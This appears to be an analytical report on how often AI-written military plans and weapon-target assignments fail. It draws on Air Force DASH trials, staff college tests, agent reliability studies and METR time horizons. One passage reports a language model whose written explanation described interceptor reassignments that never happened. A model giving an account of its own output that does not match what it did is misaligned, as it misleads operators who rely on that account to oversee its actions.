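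Training did not guarantee a better opponent either. In a separate test of seven plans, one version of the opponent had ordinary training, which gave all aircraft equal importance. One plan succeeded in 90% of runs against that version, but in 62% against defenses with no predictive model. The researchers think decoys may have misled the trained opponent. When training gave more weight to important aircraft such as bombers, the plan's success rate fell to 53%.

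In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with much simpler software and no language model. In 50 invented scenarios, the friendly side's plans won 92% of the time against a single random enemy response. When the enemy could draw eight responses and use the best one, the plans won 82% of the time. The researchers also found that a setting meant to change how each scenario was framed had no effect on the plans, and they had to repair it. A similar fault in software that checks plans could make them look robust to a change that nobody had tested.

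Huang and colleagues asked human experts and a language model to rank seven IFPV plans without running them, then compared both rankings with the simulator's. The experts' ranking matched the simulator's except that they swapped the best two plans. The language model put the right plan first but misplaced four others, including one it ranked fourth that suffered severe losses in simulation. The simulator gives more detail than the experts or the model, but agreement with it does not prove that a plan would work in reality. The same team built the planner, the simulator and the opponent. The simulated aircraft also had to follow each plan to the end without replanning, which real crews would not do.

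### Choosing weapons for targets

A plan also has to settle the weapon-target assignment, a problem that mathematicians have studied since the 1950s. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard form:

minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of those weapons sent at it. Each xᵢⱼ must be a whole number, and the total for each weapon type cannot exceed the supply. The product (Π) multiplies the miss probabilities of all the weapons sent at a target to give the chance that it survives, assuming that each weapon hits or misses independently of the others. The sum (Σ) adds up the value expected to survive across all targets.

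A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. One target is worth 10 and another 4. Weapon 1 succeeds with probability 0.8 against the first target and 0.7 against the second. Weapon 2 succeeds with probability 0.5 against the first and 0.1 against the second. If both go to the first target, it survives with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected value left is then 10 × 0.1 for that target plus 4 for the untouched one, or 5.0 out of 14. No other assignment does better:

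| Weapon 1 sent to | Weapon 2 sent to | Value left in clear weather | Cloud over both targets | Cloud over the first target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First target | First target | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| First target | Second target | 5.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Second target | First target | 6.2 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Second target | Second target | 11.1 | 12.9 | 11.1 |

Now suppose that cloud over a target cuts weapon 1's chance of success there to 0.2 but does not affect weapon 2. If the planner has no data on the cloud, it still assigns both weapons to the first target and reports an expected 5.0, when the true figure is 8.0. If cloud covers both targets, this assignment happens to remain the best one, and only the forecast is wrong. If cloud covers only the first target, the assignment is wrong too, because sending weapon 1 to the second target and weapon 2 to the first would leave 6.2.

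The arithmetic is correct in every case, so rechecking it would not reveal the mistake. Someone or something has to notice that 0.8 no longer applies. This is a realistic worry, since software missed a weather factor in a US Air Force trial of AI-written plans.

### What classical optimizers do well

With two weapons and two targets, a person can compare all four possible assignments. With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are about 10²⁶. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Ahuja and colleagues reduced the search with a technique called branch and bound. The program calculates the best result that any assignment in a group could achieve, and discards the whole group if that result is worse than a solution it has already found. In 2003 they could solve cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and get very close to the best answer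 for 200 of each within seconds.

Later methods can handle much larger problems. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) report in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* that their method can handle 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. An exact method also proves that no better assignment exists for the numbers it received, whereas a language model's answer comes without such a proof even when it is the best one.

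Other classical methods suit different conditions. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one pairing very quickly, but it cannot send two weapons at one target, so in the toy example it would return 5.6 instead of the better 5.0. Auction methods let each interceptor bid for targets and swap messages with its neighbors, which helps when radio links are poor, though the resulting assignment may not be the best one.

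All these methods need someone to turn the situation into numbers. An optimizer can't determine whether a bridge is worth 10 or 4, or read an order to leave it standing because friendly troops will need it tomorrow. A language model could turn that order into a rule for the optimizer. It could also find a weather report missing from the database and lower the 0.8 before the calculation starts.

### A language model that reassigns interceptors

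In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used a language model to assign interceptors to targets. They simulated ten interceptors defending three sites against ten incoming targets. At intervals, their software sent GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the distances, closing speeds and threat levels, along with each site's priority and the previous assignment. The model returned ten numbers, which gave each interceptor a target. A conventional guidance program then steered the interceptors until the model's next answer.

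All ten targets were hit before they reached the sites. Autenrieb and Ostermann compared the model with the Hungarian algorithm, an auction method and an optimizer that can handle more complicated constraints. They call the performance of all four "similar or comparable", but give no scores and leave thorough benchmarking to later work. They tested only one scenario, in which the targets did not maneuver. If every method can stop all ten targets, the test cannot show which is better.

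It is also unclear how much the model contributed. The first assignment came from a classical method or a random draw, and the model was prompted to keep the previous assignment unless a change was clearly better. If the run began with the Hungarian algorithm's answer, the model could have done well by leaving it unchanged.

The researchers consider it an advantage that nobody has to set numerical weights for distance, speed and priority. But the prompt still includes instructions to prefer short distances, protect the most important sites and avoid frequent changes. The model has to balance these instructions somehow, and a user cannot look up how much each one affected the result. In an ordinary optimizer, a user can see the weights, even if they are badly chosen.

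The model's explanations may not fill that gap. In Autenrieb and Ostermann's sample exchange, the model repeats the previous assignment unchanged, but its explanation describes new targets for interceptors 4 and 8. The sample may be only an illustration, but an operator who read only the explanation would wrongly believe the assignment had changed.

The safeguards around the model are more convincing. Code checks that the answer is in the right format and that every target number exists. If the answer is malformed, the software queries the model again, and after repeated errors or delays it switches to a classical optimizer. These checks catch impossible assignments, but a poor assignment in the correct format would pass. Each query took one to two seconds, which the researchers consider fast enough because such systems typically update their assignments about every one or two seconds.

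### Dividing the work

Guo and Bereyhi help explain why a language model may do well with ten interceptors and badly with hundreds. The models they tested often recognized the structure of a problem and came close to the best answer, but violated a constraint or made an arithmetic mistake. These errors became more common as the number of variables grew. They did not test weapon assignment, so their results do not give an error rate for it. They recommend letting the model interpret the problem and propose solutions while conventional software checks the numbers.

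*Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) tested a related division of labor in a simulated contest. Four defenders had to stop two or four intruders from entering a protected area within 40 seconds. In one version, a single language model acted as commander and assigned every defender. In another, each defender had its own model that could adjust its bids for tasks, and an auction algorithm settled the conflicts. All the language models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model.

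Intruders got through in 32% of the games against the commander, 29% against defenders with their own models but no auction, and 15% against the team with the auction. Most of the benefit seems to come from the auction algorithm, which stops two defenders from chasing the same intruder. Every version used language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team without them would have done even better.

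The researchers then gave the defenders' models more control over the bids, including the power to ignore an intruder. With the low-cost model, the share of games in which intruders got through rose by 38 percentage points. A near-frontier model with the same freedom did about as well as the low-cost model under tight limits. A better model also cut the central commander's failure rate by 12 points when communications were perfect. How much freedom a planning agent can safely have therefore depends partly on its model, and a strong model may not need the limits that help a weak one.

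These were abstract games on a flat map, with sensors that never missed an intruder in view. The simulation paused while a model worked out its answer. A typical answer took two seconds, but only a tenth of a second passed in the game, so the intruders could not use the delay to get closer.

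## How often are AI-written plans wrong?

In published trials, the share of AI-written plans that were faulty ranged from about 3% to 30%. People in the same trials did no better, and in one they did much worse. Nearly all the evidence comes from three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. Neither figure is an average, since the 3% comes from the best tool in the third experiment and the 30% from one company's tool in the second.

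The Air Force divides command into 52 decisions, and each DASH sprint dealt with only one of them, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Companies and a team of Air Force programmers had about two weeks to build and test a tool for that decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, worked through simulated problems with and without the tools. The table lists these sprints, a 2026 successor called MASH, and two tests of staff work.

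| Trial | Task | Speed | Published result on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide what to do about a unit or event | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Errors similar to people's, no rate given |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | Ten options in 8 seconds, against three in 16 minutes | Errors similar to people's; one company's tool about 70% valid |
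| DASH-3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one | None |
| US Army staff college | Analyze the mission | 2 hours, against about 5 | 60% equivalent to the human product |
| Test cited by Scale AI | Analyze the mission | 36% faster | Equal to or higher than control groups |

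### DASH-1 and DASH-2

In DASH-1, the tools recommended actions such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying a unit. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* describes how US and Canadian personnel first handled a combat scenario without the software and then similar scenarios with it. With the software, their average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Because the run without software always came first, practice may explain some of the improvement, but it is very unlikely to have made people seven times faster.

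Colonel Christopher Cannon, who then led the project, said in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* that machine errors were "on par with human error". He gave no error rate for the machines or the humans. If he meant that both had the same share of errors, the machines would have produced about three times as many wrong solutions along with three times as many valid ones.

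In DASH-2, six companies and the Air Force's own programmers wrote software that ranked the available weapons for each target and often gave reasons for the ranking. Battle managers tried it in 45-minute simulations, frequently with the programmers sitting next to them. The two public accounts of how well the software did leave very different impressions.

The official account is *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, by Henley, who writes for the Air Force wing that includes the squadron hosting the trials. She reported that machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds, with 30 times more options than people alone and about the same accuracy. In one case, she wrote, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

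The other account came days later, when Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told a conference in September 2025 that the software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in 16 minutes. But he added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that sends a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target in cloudy weather. Such a plan could have the right aircraft and enough fuel and still fail, because cloud can block the sensor's view.

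*Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the general called the errors subtle and blamed them on the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in all the checks. He expected later versions to account for such factors. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message. He thought the Air Force could organize its data better. The companies also had trouble combining data from different sources.

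Both accounts can be true, because software that is as accurate as people will still produce many bad plans if people do. The people in DASH-2 probably set a low standard. The scenario included Army missile defense batteries, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber capabilities, and one battle manager said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Matching people who are working with unfamiliar systems is a much weaker result than matching specialists in their own field.

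Henley's 70% is the only actual validity rate made public from DASH-2, and it applies to one company. The figure of more than 90% is an estimate of what a fix would have achieved, made after the trial had revealed the fault. A new scenario might reveal a different missing factor, so the software would need another test before anyone relied on the higher figure.

If software makes errors as often as people do but writes far more plans, it still creates more work. Two companies each generated over 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of those were valid, each problem would come with about 90 faulty options. The Air Force has not said whether the tool with the 70% rate came from either company. The tools also ranked their options. A commander would mostly care how often the first few were wrong, but no one has published that figure.

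The speed figures also conflict. Breaking Defense calculated from the general's numbers that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the project, told DefenseScoop that it was 16 times faster. Sixteen times faster than 16 minutes would be one minute, so his figure may include time people spent using the software, although he described it as the machines' speed.

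### DASH-3 and the 97% figure

The third sprint came closest to what a planning agent would do. The tools had to write courses of action that covered the main attack and the support it needed, such as refueling, intelligence and the suppression of air defenses. People from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kinds of problem. Some of the problems were routine for them, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, while others were more unusual, such as investigating an unexplained electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

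Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce their options, and that 48% of those options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard, while about 3% did not.

That comparison is between the best tool and typical people. Six companies and one Air Force team took part, but the Air Force published a score for only one tool. The others may have scored 95% or 50%. There is also no score for the best human crew, which might have come much closer to the best tool.

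Picking the highest of several scores also tends to exaggerate how good the winner is. Suppose seven tools each had a true viability rate of 90%, and evaluators scored 30 independent plans from each. By luck alone, the best of the seven would score about 97% on average. The Air Force hasn't said how many plans it scored, so we can't tell how much of the real result was luck. With several hundred varied problems per tool, the effect would be small.

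The people were also at a disadvantage, as Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved other domains. The organizers also deliberately put the participants under time pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% therefore reflects partly unfamiliar work done under stress. A full planning staff working in its own field would probably do better, but the trial can't establish by how much.

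Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets listing missiles and jammers with their chances of success. People forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. This advantage would probably carry over to actual operations, where staffs also have more to read than they can remember.

The 97% reflects the winning company's preparation of the documents as well as its software. The company had standardized the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a real operation, new reports arrive constantly in inconsistent formats, so someone would have to keep repeating this work, or another program would have to do it reliably.

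The data were unclassified approximations of the information that battle managers normally use, because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months and the Air Force wanted outside companies to take part. As a result, people couldn't draw on their knowledge of their usual systems and figures, and the tools were not tested on the real data, with whatever gaps and contradictions they contain.

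The score may have missed some errors, such as those involving weather. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. If the scenarios never put cloud between an infrared sensor and its target, a tool could score 97% and still make the mistake that General Claude described in DASH-2. Ohlund said the Air Force would add weather data to future models.

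Ohlund also said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output that a model presents as fact. That is encouraging, but a plan can use only true statements from the briefing and still send too few aircraft. It is also unclear how the winning tool worked. If it relied mainly on a conventional optimizer, its score would be weak evidence of how well a language model plans by itself.

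Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who used the tools, called some of their outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. She may have been using a weaker tool than the winner, or she may have meant that each plan needed more work. If she meant that, a plan could be judged viable even though its user still wanted to change it.

Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force's model. The 97% is therefore not the success rate of a whole plan, because the other steps can also introduce errors. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that they were not a replacement for human planners.

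### The trials of 2026

The Air Force began to connect the steps in May 2026, in an experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes a chain of three tools. The first recommended what to do about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the third added the support the best choices would need. Each simulation used tools from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools.

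This design could have shown whether a mistake by the first tool spoils the work of the other two, but the accounts of MASH give no viability score for the chain or its parts. Elizabeth Frost, who led the experiment for the laboratory, reported a "remarkable increase" in the number and quality of courses of action in the second week, but gave no figures. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

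Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour to complete one tasking, and that it could now complete five or six in that time. That is roughly ten minutes each, whereas the software generates options in seconds. People presumably spent much of the difference reading the options and choosing between them. Sochia's figure is probably a better guide than the software's speed to how much time a staff would save, although some of the improvement may have come from his team's week of practice.

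The Air Force held another DASH sprint later in 2026, with a crew led by a Space Force member. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the scenarios included difficult geography, supply problems and rules of engagement that changed during the simulation. The laboratory's software recorded how each run went, so the Air Force should have better data than in 2025, but Henley again gives no error rate. DASH-3 remains the latest sprint with a published viability score, and the models and tools have had a year to improve since then.

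### Staff colleges and the Thunderforge claim

Army trials test AI on mission analysis, an earlier and slower stage of planning. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) describes one at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students analyzed a mission by the usual method, while two others built AI agents to produce the same briefing with Palantir's Vantage software. One agent covered the general analysis, another covered intelligence, a third combined their results, and a fourth turned them into slides.

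The pair finished in two hours, including an hour to set up the agents, while the larger group took about five hours. That is about four person-hours compared with 70. The agents' briefing was 60% equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90% without the slides that depended heavily on graphics. The intelligence section scored only 30% because the agent could describe maps and diagrams but not draw them. Some risk assessments were also missing, which Weist and Kepley attributed to gaps in the instructions.

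These percentages measure how closely the agents' work matched the students', not how often the agents were wrong. An exact match scored 100%, so the agents would have gained marks for repeating the students' mistakes and could have lost marks for correcting them. Weist and Kepley judged the agents' mission statement to be clearer than the students'. They don't say who did the scoring or whether that person knew which briefing came from the agents. The trial is good evidence that two people with agents can quickly draft most of the text, but it doesn't show how much of that text was right.

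Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 with Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. In a war game about the Pacific, a team asked Donovan for a plan early on. The plan looked valid but required more resources than the team had. The players noticed only after 30 minutes of play, and they nearly lost the game because of the delay.

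Like the infrared weapon plan in DASH-2, this plan did not account for a condition that made it unworkable. Some planning designs include rule-checking code that might have caught the resource problem at once, but no such check stopped this plan from reaching the team.

In the other exercise, students wrote US policy proposals after a fictional Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the instructor considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf overstate the result when they conclude that generative AI cannot come up with a relevant factor it has not seen before. GPT-4o's training data surely included a great deal about Taiwan, the students missed it too, and newer models might not miss it. Wilcox and Metcalf also call their evidence anecdotal. The exercise does show that an omission can go unnoticed when the people and the software start from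 the same incomplete scenario.

Staff college trials can also mislead because participants choose how much to use the tool. A faculty member and a graduate wrote in War on the Rocks that students in a joint planning course used an AI tool mostly in the early steps, especially mission analysis. Students who kept using it in later steps reported better answers. They may have become more skilled, or the students who were getting poor answers may have stopped using it. The ratings also came from surveys, so students may have rated answers highly without checking them.

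The 36% time saving that Scale AI advertises is also for mission analysis. According to *Media Monitor*, planning teams in an independent test finished that step faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense* repeats the 36% figure without naming the tester or explaining the method.

The company's advertisement links the figure to Thunderforge, but the digest does not say that the teams used it, and they could have used Donovan or another product. A 36% saving is plausible because it is smaller than the gains in the Army and Air Force trials. The claim about quality is hard to use without the number of teams, the scoring method and the control groups' results. Equal quality could mean that both groups did well or that both made many mistakes. Mission analysis also comes before anyone writes a course of action,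 so even a very good result at that stage would not show that the resulting plans work.

Trials outside the United States have produced fewer public results. NATO ACT, the alliance's command for modernizing its forces, tested the planning tool Onebrief on unclassified scenarios to assess its usability and value to NATO planners. That assessment also doesn't measure how often the tool's plans would fail.

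### What "viable" leaves out

A viable plan is one that evaluators consider workable with the given forces, weapons and conditions. The Air Force pairs "viable" with "tactically valid" in its accounts of DASH but defines neither term. According to Ohlund, the tools in DASH-3 considered factors including risk, fuel, time limits, the mix of aircraft and the routes. A plan would presumably fail if an aircraft ran out of fuel or arrived too late.

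If the order is to keep enemy armor from crossing a river before dawn, a plan to bomb the bridge could be viable because the aircraft can reach it in time and the bombs can destroy it. But if the enemy has a floating bridge ready a few miles upstream, the tanks could still cross even if the bombers carried out the plan exactly.

In the IFPV simulations, attack plans failed much more often once the defenses could react to them. A viability score doesn't measure how well a plan works against an opponent who adapts, so a planning tool with a 97% viability score could still produce many plans that lose battles.

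Viability is also a minimum standard. If one plan would destroy the bridge with two aircraft and another would lose four aircraft doing the same, evaluators might pass both, and a tool that always proposed the second would score as well as one that always proposed the first. To know which plan is better, commanders need estimates of losses, the chance of success and what each plan would leave available for the next task.

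Counting plans as viable or not also treats all failures alike. One faulty plan may need a different refueling time, which a planner could fix in a minute, while another might direct a strike at a hospital. A system with 97% viable plans could therefore be safer than one with 99% if its failures were minor. DefenseScoop notes that battle managers consider the risk to civilians when they choose weapons, and the DASH-1 tools had to work within rules of engagement, but the published DASH results include no separate score for legal errors or expected civilian harm.

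Ohlund wants future experiments to move beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" to ambiguous problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer. He also said the experiments had begun to focus on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent does. These changes would make the trials more like war, but they would also make it harder to judge whether a plan is viable. Two experienced officers could disagree about whether a risky plan is acceptable, so the Air Force would need to report how often its evaluators agreed and how the plans fared against someone playing the enemy.

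## How do errors add up when an agent works through many steps?

Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan in the Air Force's model. The best tool in DASH-3 produced viable courses of action 97% of the time. If an agent handled all 13 steps and was right 97% of the time at each, and a mistake at one step didn't change the chance of a mistake at another, it would finish without an error about 67% of the time (0.97^13).

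This calculation illustrates how errors add up over many steps and does not estimate any real system's failure rate. Nobody has published success rates for the other 12 steps, and some may be much easier than writing a course of action. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Success at each step | Errors caught and corrected | Chance that all 13 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
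| 97% | None | 67% |
| 97% | 20% | 73% |
| 97% | 80% | 92% |
| 99% | None | 88% |
| 99.92% | None | 99% |

An agent that works without checks would need 99.92% accuracy at each step, or about one mistake in 1,300 steps, to get the whole chain right 99% of the time.

Checking each step helps a lot. If a checker catches 80% of the errors at each step and the agent corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the chain succeeds about 92% of the time. Without a checker, the agent would need 99.4% accuracy at each step to do as well. But the checker has to be good at finding the errors this agent makes. A second copy of the same language model, reading the same data, may catch far fewer than 80%.

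### Related errors and repairs

Errors in a real operation are often related. If a database gives the wrong position for an enemy battalion, the route, the choice of weapon and the timing may all be wrong. When each of the 13 steps succeeds 97% of the time, the whole chain can succeed anywhere from 61% to 97% of the time, depending on how the errors are related. The rate is 97% if all the steps fail in the same operations, and 61% if no two steps ever fail in the same operation.

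Errors that share a cause make the average look better, but they are also harder to catch by checking. The DASH-2 software that sent an infrared weapon into cloud had not accounted for the weather. An agent could have rechecked that plan ten times against the same data and passed it every time.

An agent that notices its mistakes can do better than the simple calculation suggests. For example, it may assign a refueling aircraft, discover while planning the route that the aircraft is too far away, and choose another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, credits much of the recent progress of agents to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. But an agent can correct a mistake only if some feedback reveals it and the agent can still undo it. It can rewrite a draft order repeatedly but may be unable to recall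 a missile, so the same error rate is much more dangerous at the end of the chain than at the beginning.

### Average success and repeated success

An agent's usual score is its average success rate over a set of tasks, but two agents with the same average can differ greatly in consistency. Suppose one agent always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task. Both average 60%. If each agent tries every task five times, the first succeeds on all five tries for 60% of the tasks, and the second for only about 8%. The second agent would solve about 99% of the tasks at least once, but that is useful only if someone can tell which try was right.

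In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models, the newest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks, such as searching the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

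Over 24 months of new releases, the models became much more accurate, but overall reliability improved only a little, and hardly at all on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a problem.

The researchers also made tools fail at random, changed data formats and reworded the instructions. Most models performed well despite broken tools and new formats, but several did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. That would be a problem in a headquarters, because two commanders rarely word an order the same way.

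Recent models' stated confidence matched their average accuracy more closely than that of earlier models, but on the general tasks it was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A staff using such an agent couldn't rely on its stated confidence to decide which plans to check first.

Rabanser and colleagues used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and only 26 customer service tasks. They also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026, which may be more consistent. Their recommendation that agents should be more reliable the more freely they act still seems right. They point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own.

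### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time horizon measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve to show how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the agent is predicted to succeed 50% and 80% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that both refer to human working time. The agent is usually several times faster. The figures below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data in October 2026.

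| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Newer models have gone well beyond this. Claude Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, reached about four hours at an 80% success rate, and METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and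 that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. He gives no success rate, so this is presumably the 50% horizon.

For military use the 80% column matters more, and even 80% is a low standard. The AI critic Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the others, which is plausible but untested.

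The table also shows that real agents don't behave like the chain of independent steps. If an agent had the same small risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In the table, it is between a tenth and a fifth. Length therefore explains only part of the failures, and agents must fail some short tasks while finishing some long ones. METR found this directly with GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

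The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time would hardly change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. An increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

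METR's original tasks are also tidier than most work, since each has clear instructions and a computer can check the result. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how well its agents did its own researchers' work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

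In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He says current METR-style estimates are more than 30 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider could be up to ten times faster. That explains at most a tenfold difference, so most real work must also be harder for agents than the test tasks.

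Work that needs judgment is harder still. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for employees. Military planning combines work that is easy to check, such as counting missiles, with judgments that are hard to check, such as what losses a commander would accept. No one has published a time horizon for military planning, and METR expects horizons in different fields to differ by several orders of magnitude.

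### Teams of agents

Dividing the work among several agents adds places for errors to enter. If one agent overestimates a route's chance of success and passes the figure on, the agent that writes the plan will rely on it. *The Digital Battle Staff* (Marshall, 2026), in which a retired US Army officer argues for organizing agents like a military staff, summarizes two studies of this problem.

In 180 experiments by researchers at Google and MIT, teams of agents did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on tasks where each step depended on the one before. Errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams without a central coordinator and 4.4 times in teams with one. Berkeley researchers examined over 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems, which failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time. About two-thirds of the failures happened because the task was badly specified or the result wasn't properly checked.

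The failure rates apply to the systems and tasks of 2025, so they are a poor guide to what a planning team would achieve now. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a later Anthropic experiment with a much larger team. Claude Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days, and they built a working operating system from an empty folder. A team that size must have made many mistakes, but it presumably succeeded because the agents also tested and reviewed the code, which let them find most of the mistakes that mattered.

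This is one demonstration chosen by the model's maker, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, which shows that a good check helps more than a modest improvement at each step. Software is unusually easy to check because an agent can test it by running it. A military planning agent can test its plan only in a simulator, which may model the enemy incorrectly.

### Are some tasks beyond a language model?

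Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the IT company Infosys, argues that some of these errors will remain no matter how much the technology improves. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites his argument as a reason for caution about the Pentagon's Agent Network.

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) starts from the number of operations a language model performs. The model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and performs roughly N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The prompt's content doesn't change this number. On Sikka and Sikka's computer, a small Llama model performed about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whether it asked about renewable energy or for the solution to an equation.

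If a task needs more operations than a model performs, the model can get it right only by luck. One paper uses this limit to derive a theorem about problems described in a prompt. If the problem's size, n, is smaller than the prompt's length, and the number of steps needed to solve it grows as n³ or faster, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". The paper adds that one agent generally can't verify another's answer to such a problem, because the verifier has the same limit.

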